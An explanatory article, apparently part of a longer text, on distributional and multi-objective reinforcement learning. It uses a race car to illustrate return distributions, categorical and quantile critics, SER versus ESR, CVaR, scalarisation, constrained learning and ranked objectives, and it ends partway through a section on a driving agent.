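# Distributional reinforcement learning for agents that trade off time, energy and several opponents

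## Rewards with several parts and returns that vary

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a game-playing program learns by trial and error. After it acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Most standard methods use a single reward and predict only the average total. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each objective, meaning each thing it should do well on. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the range of possible totals and their probabilities instead of only the average. Both are useful for an agent that has to finish fast, save energy and beat several opponents when the results are uncertain.

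### States, actions and returns

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents with conflicting objectives, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. At every step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. The reward function then gives a number, and the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

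The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards weighted less: R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight when γ is 0.99, and about 35 per cent when γ is 0.9.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process as one whose reward is a vector, with one number for each of two or more objectives. Only the reward function differs from the single-objective case, but the return and its average become vectors too. The average return is enough to rank any two policies when there is one reward. With several, one policy may have the better average time and the other the better average energy use, and ranking them then requires a utility function, a rule that turns a vector of returns into one number.

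Engineers often avoid the problem by combining all the objectives into one hand-tuned reward before training starts. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers then adjust the penalties and retrain the agent until its behaviour seems acceptable, having seen only a few of the possible trade-offs. They point to two studies of a wet clutch, whose piston should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions on the two objectives and found some policies better than the first study's.

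### A race car with a battery and two rivals

Consider a race car that starts behind two rivals and carries a battery with a limited charge. Its state includes its position and speed, the charge left, and the positions and speeds of the rivals. Its actions are steering, braking and how much battery power to deploy. At each step it receives three rewards:

- **Time:** minus the number of seconds that have passed.
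- **Energy:** minus the percentage points of charge spent, so braking that recovers energy earns a positive reward.
- **Places:** +1 for each rival the car passes and −1 for each rival that passes it.

The objectives conflict because using battery power to go faster and overtake drains the charge. In the following example, a car passes a rival during a three-lap race and later loses the place. Each lap counts as one step to keep the arithmetic short, although a real controller acts many times a second.

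| | Time | Energy | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap 1 | −90 | −4 | +1 |
| Lap 2 | −92 | −3 | 0 |
| Lap 3 | −89 | −5 | −1 |
| Return, γ = 1 | −271 | −12 | 0 |
| Return, γ = 0.9 | −244.89 | −10.75 | +0.19 |

The last row shows that discounting can distort the return. The car finishes in the same position it started in, but its discounted return includes a net gain of a fifth of a place because the gain came early and the loss late. Tasks that never end need γ below 1 to keep the sum finite. A race does end, so the designer can set γ to 1 and make the return reflect the actual race time and finishing order.

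### From average returns to whole distributions

A critic is the learned model that predicts returns and guides the policy. The usual critic stores Q(s,a), the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It can learn before the race is over, because averages at successive steps hang together through Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

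Q(s,a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(S′,A′)]

E stands for the average, R for the immediate reward, and S′ and A′ for the next state and action. *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning* (Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) applies the equation to a train commute of three five-minute legs. One day in five the train breaks down, which adds 15 minutes. The equation predicts 18 minutes from the first station, 13 from the second and 8 from the third, assuming no breakdown so far. But the full commute always takes either 15 or 30 minutes, never 18.

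The same three researchers, in the technical paper behind that example, took the averages out of the equation. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write Z(s,a) for the random return itself, whose average is Q(s,a), and obtain

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′,A′)

The raised D marks equality in distribution, which means that each value has the same probability on both sides, even if the two sides differ on a single run. To compute the right-hand side, we take the return distribution of every possible next state and action, multiply its values by γ, add the reward, and mix the resulting distributions according to how likely each next step is. In the commute example, the critic's distribution at the first station is then 15 minutes with probability 0.8 and 30 minutes with probability 0.2.

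For a fixed policy, repeatedly applying the distributional Bellman equation is a sound way to learn the distribution of returns. Bellemare and colleagues proved that each application cuts the largest gap between the guessed and true distributions to at most γ times its former size, where γ is the discount factor. They measure the gap in Wasserstein distance, roughly the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, times how far it has to move.

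When the agent improves its policy as it learns, its estimates of average return still converge quickly, but the predicted distributions may never converge. In their counterexample, one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal probability, where ε is tiny and positive, so the second action is better by ε on average. Suppose the critic underestimates the second action's return by 2ε. The action's estimated average is then −ε, so the agent picks the first action and the critic predicts a certain return of 0, whereas the best policy's return would be close to +1 or −1. The error in the distribution has grown from 2ε to 1, while the error in the average is only ε.

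The equation stays the same when R and Z are vectors. Z then has a joint distribution over time, energy and places, which is much harder to store than a distribution over one number, so it helps to start with a single reward.

### Two plans with the same average

A race car can follow one of two plans. In the first, it tucks in behind a rival to save energy. If the rival keeps up its pace, the car finishes with 10 per cent of charge left in its battery. If the rival slows, the car uses up its reserve getting past and finishes with 0 per cent. The two outcomes are equally likely. In the second plan, the car drives alone at a moderate pace and always finishes with 5 per cent.

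Both plans average 5, so a critic that stores only Q gives them the same value. Suppose the car needs 3 per cent to get back to the pits. The first plan strands it in every second race and the second plan never does. If the team needs 8 per cent instead, only the first plan can deliver it. A wide spread is therefore sometimes useful, but the designer has to be able to see it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one of several works to stress that equal averages can hide very different risks, and it names robotics, finance and drone control as areas where this matters.

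Animals also seem to care about the spread. In the lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) cites a 1980 foraging experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam in which well-fed and hungry birds had opposite preferences when one option was a 50–50 gamble.

### How a critic stores a distribution

An exact return distribution soon becomes too large to store. Bellemare notes that if a state has four possible successors, each with m possible returns, the state itself may have 4m possible returns, and the number can multiply again one step further back. Practical critics therefore store a fixed-size approximation.

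A categorical critic fixes a row of possible returns, or bins, and learns a probability for each. Bellemare and colleagues used 51 bins spaced evenly from −10 to 10, hence the name of their algorithm, C51. A toy version with bins at 0, 5 and 10 is enough to show the update. Say the car receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state where the critic predicts the gamble from above, 0 or 10 at even odds. With γ = 0.9 the two possible returns become

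1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

The value 10 has its own bin, which receives the full probability of 0.5. The value 1 has no bin, so the bins at 0 and 5 share its probability of 0.5, with the nearer bin receiving more. Because 1 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, the bin at 0 receives 0.4 and the bin at 5 receives 0.1. The target is therefore (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). If the critic's probabilities were (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), moving them a tenth of the way to the target would give (0.22, 0.55, 0.23). C51 makes the equivalent update to a neural network, using a gradient step that reduces the mismatch between the predicted probabilities and the target.

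Splitting the probability in this way preserves the average of 5.5 but spreads out the distribution, since the target gives a tenth of the probability to a return of 5, which cannot occur. The limited range of the bins is a second weakness. Any return beyond the outermost bins is counted in the last one, so the designer of a race-time critic would have to know the slowest plausible race in advance.

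Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, turned the scheme round. Their quantile critic fixes the probabilities and learns the locations. It keeps N points of equal weight, often called particles, and each one estimates a particular percentile of the return. With two points these are the 25th and the 75th. The update for a point θ at level τ (0.25 or 0.75 here) is

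θ ← θ + α(τ − 1[r + γz′ < θ])

where α is a step size, z′ is a return sampled from the next state's distribution, and the bracketed term is 1 if the sampled target falls below θ and 0 if not. Put the points at 2 and 8, set α to 0.1, and use the same gamble. If the sampled target is 10, it lies above both points, and they rise to 2.025 and 8.075. If it is 1, it lies below both, and they fall to 1.925 and 7.975. The two cases are equally likely, so on balance the lower point drifts down towards 1 and the upper one drifts up towards 10. How far away the target lies makes no difference to the step, only which side it is on, and a point comes to rest when the right share of targets falls below it.

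A quantile critic doesn't need a preset range of returns, so it suits returns whose scale varies from state to state. However, it can represent the tails of the distribution poorly. With only two points, for example, its estimates would barely reflect a crash that happens in one race out of twenty. Dabney and colleagues used 200 points in their main experiments, which puts the lowest at the 0.25 per cent level.

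They tested both kinds of critic on 57 Atari games against DQN, the average-only method that both extend. The median best score, as a percentage of a human baseline, was 79 for DQN, 178 for C51 and 211 for the better quantile version. The means are less consistent between papers. C51's was 701 per cent in this comparison and 1010 per cent in the original paper. The gains over DQN are large, but they provide little evidence about how well the agents handle risk, because all three simply picked the action with the highest average. Bellemare and colleagues call it surprising that the distribution helped at all under that rule. They suggest that it helps an approximate critic learn, for instance by providing a more stable target, and they left acting on the full distribution to future work.

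### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from the environment. For the car, this means gusts, changing grip, mechanical faults and anything its sensors miss. The Atari emulator is fully predictable, yet Gendron-Bellemare and colleagues found two peaks in their agent's predictions for Pong, because the agent could not see the internal state that determines when a point registers.

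The agent's own random choices also make returns vary. A policy may assign probabilities to several actions, and during training it usually has to so that the agent tries new things. In Space Invaders, the same agent learned to predict the chance that it would make a mistake and lose. If a car explores at random in practice but follows a deterministic policy on race day, its race-day returns no longer vary for this reason.

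Hayes and colleagues observe that other road users make the outcome of a planned journey less certain. Opponents do the same for the car, since a rival may defend a corner or yield it. A critic can treat rivals as part of the environment while their behaviour is stable, but if they are also learning, the distribution the critic has learned goes out of date.

The predicted distribution describes the randomness of the returns, not the agent's uncertainty about its estimate, a distinction that Dabney and colleagues make. A critic with little data can therefore predict a narrow distribution and be quite wrong.

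### Similar names and a short history

Distributional reinforcement learning differs from two approaches with similar names. "Distributed" reinforcement learning spreads the training over many machines, regardless of what the critic predicts. A method can be both distributed and distributional, like the 2018 algorithm in *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* by Gabriel Barth-Maron and colleagues. "Distributionally robust" methods guard against a wrong model, such as a simulator with more grip than the real track, by looking for a policy that does well under the worst of a set of plausible probability distributions. A distributional critic does not provide this protection by itself.

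The default measure of a policy has been an average since the 1950s. Bellemare quotes Richard Bellman's 1957 remark that using some average was "fairly unanimously accepted". Work on the distribution of returns goes back almost as far, to Jaquette in 1973 and Sobel in 1982, and Morimura and colleagues brought it into risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in 2010. The papers on C51 and the quantile critic, both from 2017, made distributional learning a general approach. C51 worked before anyone could fully explain why. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) then proved in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that categorical learning from samples converges. The idea also reached neuroscience. *Learning to Play* (2026), which covers distributional DQN as textbook material, describes experiments by Dabney and colleagues in which dopamine signals in mice matched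 the distributional algorithms. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland published the first comprehensive book on the subject, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, in 2023. Recent work uses the distributions for more specific purposes. For example, *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises differences between the return distributions of clinically similar patients. Vector rewards have a separate literature, going back at least to work by White in 1982, and Röpke devotes a chapter to combining them with return distributions.

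## Choosing between one good run and a good average

The designer of a race car has to decide early whether success means a good result in each race or good averages over many races. This choice can reverse the ranking of two policies even when everyone agrees on what time, energy and places are worth. Mathematically, the designer chooses whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging.

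### Utility before or after the average

The user prefers whichever of two return vectors has the higher value under the utility function u. Röpke illustrates this with a traffic light. One setting delays each vehicle by 10 minutes and scores 9 out of 10 for safety, while another delays it by 8 minutes and scores 7. Weighting the negated delay by 0.3 and the safety score by 0.7 gives utilities of 3.3 and 2.5, so the slower, safer setting is better. A weighted sum is the simplest kind of utility function, but Röpke cites work on travel, health and farming in which researchers needed non-linear functions to describe people's preferences.

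The return vector Z varies from run to run, which leaves two ways to score a policy:

SER = u(E[Z])

ESR = E[u(Z)]

For scalarised expected returns (SER), we average each objective over many runs and apply the utility function u to the averages. For expected scalarised returns (ESR), we apply u to each run's returns and average the utilities. If u is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ is w₁E[Z₁] + w₂E[Z₂]. If u is non-linear, the two scores can differ, and the policy that maximises one may not maximise the other.

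*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable. The patient's utility is the product of the two scores, which rewards balance. Plan A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and plan B always gives (0.45, 0.45).

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average returns | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.45) |
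| SER | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 |
| ESR | ½(1 × 0) + ½(0 × 1) = 0 | 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 |

Plan A is better under SER, and plan B is better under ESR. The patient will probably have the treatment only once, so ESR is the right criterion and plan B is the right choice.

For the race car, suppose the first number is speed and the second is the energy left at the finish, both scored from 0 to 1. Under plan A, the car either drives at full speed and finishes with an empty battery, or saves its charge and finishes slowly. Under plan B, it drives moderately fast and keeps some charge in every race. A team that needs both speed and leftover energy in the same race should choose B. Plan A has the better average on each objective, so a designer who compared only averages would reject B.

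### How many races make an average

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) points out that SER assumes the user runs the policy often enough for the averages to materialise. A season has a limited number of races, so the number required matters. Suppose the team applies the product utility to its mean scores over n independent races. The expected utility of plan A is then 0.25 × (1 − 1/n), which is 0 for one race, 0.125 for two and 0.2 for five. Plan B stays at 0.2025, so plan A overtakes it only when the team averages over at least six races.

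A non-linear utility can also make it worthwhile to randomise. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) works through a small problem with two objectives and three actions, where the utility is the logarithm of the product of the returns. Under SER, the best policy flips a coin between the two extreme actions. Its average returns have a product of 25, although the product in any single run is only 9. Under ESR, the best policy always takes the middle action, which no weighted sum of the objectives would select, and gets a product of 16 every time.

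Choosing at random may be unacceptable in some settings. Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object to a random choice of medicine, and they warn against any policy that might drain a reservoir onto a town.

### Matching the criterion to the user

ESR suits a single race because the team has to accept that one result. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction with a commuter. SER is suitable if the employer is flexible and early days make up for late ones, but ESR is better if the employer fines every late arrival, because each journey then has to succeed on its own.

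A season's energy bill depends on total consumption, so SER suits it. With a flat price per unit, the bill is linear in the energy used, so the two criteria agree. The choice matters if the supplier adds a surcharge for energy used above a seasonal allowance.

Many teams care about both the individual race and the season. Kim and colleagues cover both with a single formula, G(E[F(Z)]). F scores the returns Z of each run with one or more numbers, and G combines the averages of those numbers. SER is the case in which F leaves the returns unchanged, and ESR is the case in which G only adds up the averages.

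Suppose a team scores each policy by its chance of gaining a place in a race. It then subtracts 0.15 for each percentage point by which the policy's average use of battery charge per race, taken over the season, exceeds 12 points. An attacking policy gains a place in 80 per cent of races and always spends 14 points, so it scores 0.80 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.50. A steadier policy gains a place in 60 per cent of races and spends either 8 or 14 points with equal probability. It averages 11 points, so it incurs no penalty and scores 0.60. If the designer wrongly applied the penalty to each race separately, the steadier policy would incur it in half its races and score 0.45, and the attacking policy would score higher.

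Mertens and colleagues add a third timescale, the single step. The injury from a collision rises steeply with the force of impact, so a series of light bumps does less harm than one hard crash. The designer should therefore apply the utility to each impact before summing over the race.

To show that the timescale changes behaviour, the researchers trained agents to assign three workers to three toxic jobs every day for a month, with soft limits on each worker's exposure of 25 units a day and 400 a month. When they applied utility per day, the agent tended to leave the workers on the jobs that matched their skills. The most skilled worker would then receive about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic job, which is within the daily limit but adds up to 525 over 30 days. Under ESR the agent rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Under SER it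 protected two workers and sacrificed the third. When the researchers multiplied the utilities for all three timescales, the agent sacrificed the third worker more often.

Each criterion had its own learning algorithm, which may explain part of the difference, and was tested with only three random seeds. The last result is still a useful warning, because the utility functions added up the three workers' scores and so allowed the agent to trade one worker's safety for that of the other two. Combining the timescales did not prevent this.

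### Limits on the bad runs

ESR is still an average, so a few terrible races can disappear among many good ones unless u penalises them heavily. *R2L* (2025) lists several measures for users who worry about this, including value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR). The value at risk at level α is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of runs. CVaR is the average return within that fraction, so it also registers how bad the bad runs are. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, define it as

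CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(t) dt

where Z is now a single return and q(t) is its value at quantile t. Take the two energy plans from the previous section, one of which leaves 0 or 10 per cent of charge at even odds while the other always leaves 5. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average and both plans score 5. At α = 0.2 the gamble scores 0 and the safe plan still scores 5. At α = 0.75, the worst three quarters of the gamble's runs include every run that ends at 0 and half of those that end at 10, which gives (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 3.33.

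A common shortcut for calculating CVaR is to average all returns at or below the value at risk. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) specifies that this holds for continuous distributions, but in the last example it would give 5 instead of 3.33. If a quantile critic has 200 particles, the CVaR at 5 per cent is the mean of the lowest ten.

The meaning of α needs checking in every paper and code library. For a cost such as charge used, the bad runs are at the top of the distribution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to this upper end, but α is the bad fraction of runs in one of its formulas and the remaining fraction in another. An α of 0.05 could therefore mean the worst 5 per cent of runs or the worst 95 per cent.

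CVaR is closely related to ESR. Ávila Pires and colleagues build on a 2011 result by Bäuerle and Ott, which amounts to

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b + (1/α) E[min(Z − b, 0)] }

For a fixed threshold b, the expression in braces is an expected utility in which each point of shortfall below b subtracts 1/α. To maximise CVaR, the designer must search for the policy and the threshold together. In the example with α = 0.75, the best threshold is 10, which again gives 10 − (0.5 × 10)/0.75 = 3.33. Training is harder than for an average because CVaR depends on whole runs. CVaR also has no Bellman recursion on the ordinary states, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*.

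Other common requirements can be written as statements about the return distribution. In the table, L is the charge left at the finish, C is the charge spent, and T is the race time in seconds.

| What the team wants | Statement |
|---|---|
| Enough charge to reach the pits, even in bad races | CVaR₀.₀₅(L) ≥ 3 |
| An energy budget for the season | E[C] ≤ 12 |
| An energy budget for each race | P(C ≤ 12) ≥ 0.99 |
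| A target time | maximise P(T ≤ 270) |
| As little delay beyond the target as possible | minimise E[max(T − 270, 0)] |

The season and race energy budgets are easy to confuse. A car that uses either 6 or 18 points per race, with equal probability, averages 12 and so exactly meets the season budget, but it exceeds the race budget in half its races on average.

The target time is an ESR objective whose utility is 1 if the car meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. An agent trained on it gains nothing by going faster once it can no longer finish within 270 seconds. The objective in the last row avoids this by penalising every second of delay. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest handling constraints in general the same way, by having the agent minimise the average violation.

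ESR cannot express some preferences. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises it for covering only expectations of some function of the return. For example, ESR cannot express a preference for low variance, because variance compares each race with the policy's own average, which a fixed u cannot do.

### When the user cannot state a utility function

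Hayes and colleagues recommend a utility-based approach. The designer first collects what is known about the user's utility and decides which kinds of policy are acceptable, for example whether they may be random. Together, these determine which policies to compute, which algorithm to use and how the user will make the final choice. The older, axiomatic approach assumes that the Pareto front is the right solution for every user. Hayes and colleagues object that the front is often too large to compute, and that much of the effort may go into policies the user would never want.

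Some critics of the utility-based approach think a single reward can express any goal, and others dismiss multi-objective and risk-aware learning as special cases. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reply that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case, with one objective and a utility function that leaves the return unchanged. That is correct, but a more general framework isn't always worth the extra work.

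A more practical objection is that users cannot write down their utility function. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company deciding whether to divert workers to risky exploration. If it then fails to deliver on its contracts, it pays a known penalty and suffers damage to its reputation that nobody can price. A race team would find it just as hard to say how many seconds a finishing place is worth.

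A system can ask users to compare options instead of asking them for a utility formula. Röpke assumes only that people choose between options as if they had a utility function, whether or not they can describe it. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) presents a procedure that shows the user two options at a time and uses the answers so far to pick the next pair. It optimistically assumes that the user has one true utility function and never answers wrongly.

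*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that comparisons between runs can identify a user's overall utility but not the separate objectives behind it. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by collecting each judgement under a stated set of weights, but the person judging must then apply weights that may not be their own.

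For ESR the questions must include gambles. Suppose the team always prefers to finish with more charge. The utilities x, √x and x² are all consistent with that preference, and questions about guaranteed outcomes on this objective cannot distinguish them. But they rank the two energy plans differently, where one plan guarantees 5 per cent charge and the other gives a 50–50 chance of 0 or 10 per cent. With x the plans tie, with √x the guaranteed 5 per cent is better (2.24 against 1.58), and with x² the gamble is better (50 against 25). Under SER the plans tie for all three utilities, because both average 5 per cent. The designer therefore has to ask whether the team would take the gamble over the guaranteed 5 per cent.

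The other reply is to train several policies and let the user choose among them. In the mining example, Vamplew and colleagues propose training a policy for each of several estimates of the reputational damage, so that managers can compare the results before committing. They suggest the same for CVaR, with one policy per level of α. This seems the better option when the user is unsure about only one or two numbers, since people usually find it easier to judge results than to set parameters. But the user still needs to see the right results. A team that cares about single races should see the spread of race outcomes, because season averages would make plan A look better than plan B.

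### A procedure for choosing

1. Ask when the user gains or loses: at single moments, at the end of each race or over a season.
2. Check whether a weighted sum describes the user's preferences over the range of returns the car can reach. If it does, SER and ESR agree and the choice between them doesn't matter.
3. If it doesn't, use ESR when each race counts by itself and SER when only averages over many races count. For a handful of races, calculate the expected utility of their average, as in the six-race example.
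4. If some objectives count per race and others per season, score each race first and then combine the averages.
5. Add any limits on bad runs. For CVaR, write down the objective, the direction that counts as bad and the fraction α.
6. Simulate two or three simple policies and rank them under each criterion still in contention. If the rankings differ, show the user the individual runs and ask which policy they would rather have.

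## Stating the trade-off between objectives

A designer who knows whether single races or season averages matter still has to specify how much of one objective the agent may give up for another. The most common tool is a scalarisation, a rule that combines the objectives into one number. The designer can also set limits, rank the objectives, or control how strongly each one changes the policy during training.

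### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, the weights act as exchange rates between the objectives. For the race car, weights of 1 per second and 3 per place mean that the car should accept a race up to 3 seconds slower to gain a place.

Weighted sums are popular because they keep learning simple. Each step gives a single weighted reward, these rewards add up over a race, and the Bellman equation still holds, so any standard algorithm will work. Hayes and colleagues add that a weighted sum is the right description when every objective has a market price.

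Without such prices, the weights are hard to choose because their effect depends on what the agent can do. Doubling the weight on power output, for example, does not double the power a plant produces. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated dog to run with different penalties on energy use. It ran with a weight of 0.01 but crawled with a weight of 0.1, even though 0.1 worked well when the task was to walk.

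Weighted sums also rule out some compromises between objectives. Suppose three policies have the average returns (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the first objective has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). The larger of the first and last sums is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects (4, 4).

The policy at (4, 4) is still on the Pareto front, the set of policies whose average returns cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. But it lies in a dent in the front, so maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives cannot find it. That method can only find policies on the convex hull, the outline left after bridging every dent with a straight line.

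If only averages count, a coin flip between the two extremes, like the one in the previous section, avoids this blind spot because it averages (5, 5). Hayes and colleagues point out that if randomised policies are acceptable, mixtures of the policies on the convex hull are enough to build the whole Pareto front. The blind spot therefore matters when the policy has to be deterministic or when each race counts by itself (ESR).

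### Distance to an ideal point

Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point z, which has the best conceivable value on every objective. It selects the policy with the smallest value of

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the policy's average return on objective i. Only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall counts. With the ideal point at (10, 10) and equal weights, this rule selects (4, 4):

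| Average returns | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Chebyshev distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 3 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |

Other weights select other policies. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the distances are 3, 4.2 and 7, so (10, 0) is closest. In theory, each point on the Pareto front has some set of weights that selects it, whatever the front's shape. With equal weights, the coin flip would be closer than any of the three policies, at 2.5, if the team accepted random policies and cared only about averages.

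In practice the results are mixed. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the two rules in Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it. Their version has ten optimal trade-offs on a front that curves inwards. Across 11 weight settings, weighted sums found two of the ten and Chebyshev found three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs for every action and needs no weights, found nine.

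In a second task with three objectives, weighted sums did better than the Chebyshev method, finding 12 trade-offs against 9 and reaching a hypervolume of 71 against 49. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the policies match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. A set of policies can miss some trade-offs and still have a high hypervolume. In Deep Sea Treasure, weighted sums found two policies, which together achieved 97 per cent of the maximum hypervolume.

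Chebyshev did poorly partly because a maximum does not add up over steps. The totals for the whole race determine which objective is furthest behind, but the agent has to choose one action at a time. Shah and Jeewa note that the method is not guaranteed to converge to a Pareto-optimal policy.

Training neural networks with the strict Chebyshev rule adds a second problem. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, explain that each update improves only the objective that is currently worst, and training becomes unstable when a different objective becomes the worst. A smoothed version gives every objective some influence. It behaves like the strict rule when its parameter μ is small and like a weighted sum when μ is large.

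Their method sharpens the rule during training and softens it whenever the objectives' updates to the network conflict. They tested it on a ground robot that had to find objects, explore and avoid exposure. The strict Chebyshev rule had a hypervolume of 0.122, a weighted sum 0.199 and their method 0.291. But most of the gain seems to come from another component, which removes the conflicting parts of the updates. Without it the hypervolume fell to 0.187, whereas the full method with μ fixed at 5 reached 0.290.

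The designer also needs an ideal point, which for the car would be the fastest possible race, the lowest possible energy use and both rivals passed, all at once. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take the desired trade-off as an input, notes that this point is usually unknown in reinforcement learning and estimates it from the results so far, so the target moves while the agent learns. In its tests, smoothed Chebyshev was the most reliable rule on fronts with deep dents.

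### Limits with an adjustable penalty

Teams often find it easier to state a limit than a weight. "Use at most 12 points of charge per race on average" is in units they already understand. The standard method turns the limit into a penalty λ per unit of cost and adjusts the penalty during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the policy's average cost, d is the limit and α is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price. It rises while C is above d and falls while C is below d.

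Of the two policies in the previous section, the attacking one gains a place in 80 per cent of races and uses 14 points of charge, while the steadier one gains a place in 60 per cent and uses 11 on average. At a price of λ per point of charge, they score 0.8 − 14λ and 0.6 − 11λ, so the steadier policy is better once λ exceeds 0.067. With α = 0.01, the price starts at 0 and rises by 0.02 at each update while the car attacks. At 0.08 the car switches to the steadier policy. The price then falls by 0.01 per update, and after two updates it reaches 0.06 and the car attacks again.

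The car ends up attacking in every third round of training and so averages exactly 12 points, but neither policy alone meets the limit exactly. For any fixed λ the agent maximises a weighted sum, so the method misses the same solutions that a weighted sum misses. If the team asked for the highest value of the first objective with at least 4 on the second, the penalty would make a deterministic agent alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and never settle on (4, 4).

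Real agents change their behaviour gradually, which makes the swings worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain that λ is a running total of past violations. When the cost falls to the limit, λ is at its highest and keeps pushing the agent to be too cautious. An earlier remedy also uses the current violation and its rate of change, but it needs careful tuning for each task.

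Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a temporary one that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly. They also estimate how much of the change in cost comes from noise and from shifts in the policy, and correct the penalty for it. In their tests, these changes made violations up to 74 per cent less frequent and up to 89 per cent smaller. By design, the temporary limit allows violations early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real track.

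To enforce the budget in nearly every race instead of on average, the designer can set the cost to 1 for a race that uses more than 12 points and 0 otherwise, then limit the average cost to 0.01. Some limits, such as a minimum distance from a rival, have to hold in every situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to learn a separate penalty for each state. On eight tasks, this method achieved high returns with fewer violations during training than the usual penalty update.

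A limit also doesn't specify how valuable it is to do better than it requires. A car that uses 12 points satisfies the budget as well as one that uses 8. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the other objectives.

### Strict priorities

Some teams can rank their objectives but cannot say how much of one they would give up for another. They can set strict, or lexicographic, priorities, so that the agent optimises the most important objective first and uses each lower one only to choose among the policies that remain. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing lanes, where avoiding a collision comes first, staying in lane second and speed third.

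Their definition includes a tolerance for each objective. A policy survives a round if its average return is within the tolerance of the best policy still in contention. Suppose a team ranks places above time:

| Policy | Places gained | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 270 |
| B | 1.15 | 268 |
| C | 0.90 | 262 |

With no tolerance, A wins by 0.05 of a place. With a tolerance of 0.1, A and B both survive the first round and B wins on time. C needs a tolerance of at least 0.3. Setting the tolerance is therefore itself a trade-off, and the designer has to consider the scale of the rewards. Qiu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on thresholds that need repeated tuning.

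A very large weight on places is slightly different from a strict priority, because a big enough time gain can still outweigh a small enough chance of losing a place. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical study of strict priorities, identifies a condition under which no single reward can express the user's ranking. It also shows that, under its assumptions, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal from every starting state, which is not generally true of problems with limits.

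### A driving agent with ranked objectives

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* by Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), a different work with the same main title, combines a ranking of objectives with distributional critics. The agent drives through junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. Safety comes first, followed by risk (such as keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The ranking is a preorder, so it may leave some objectives unranked relative to each other.

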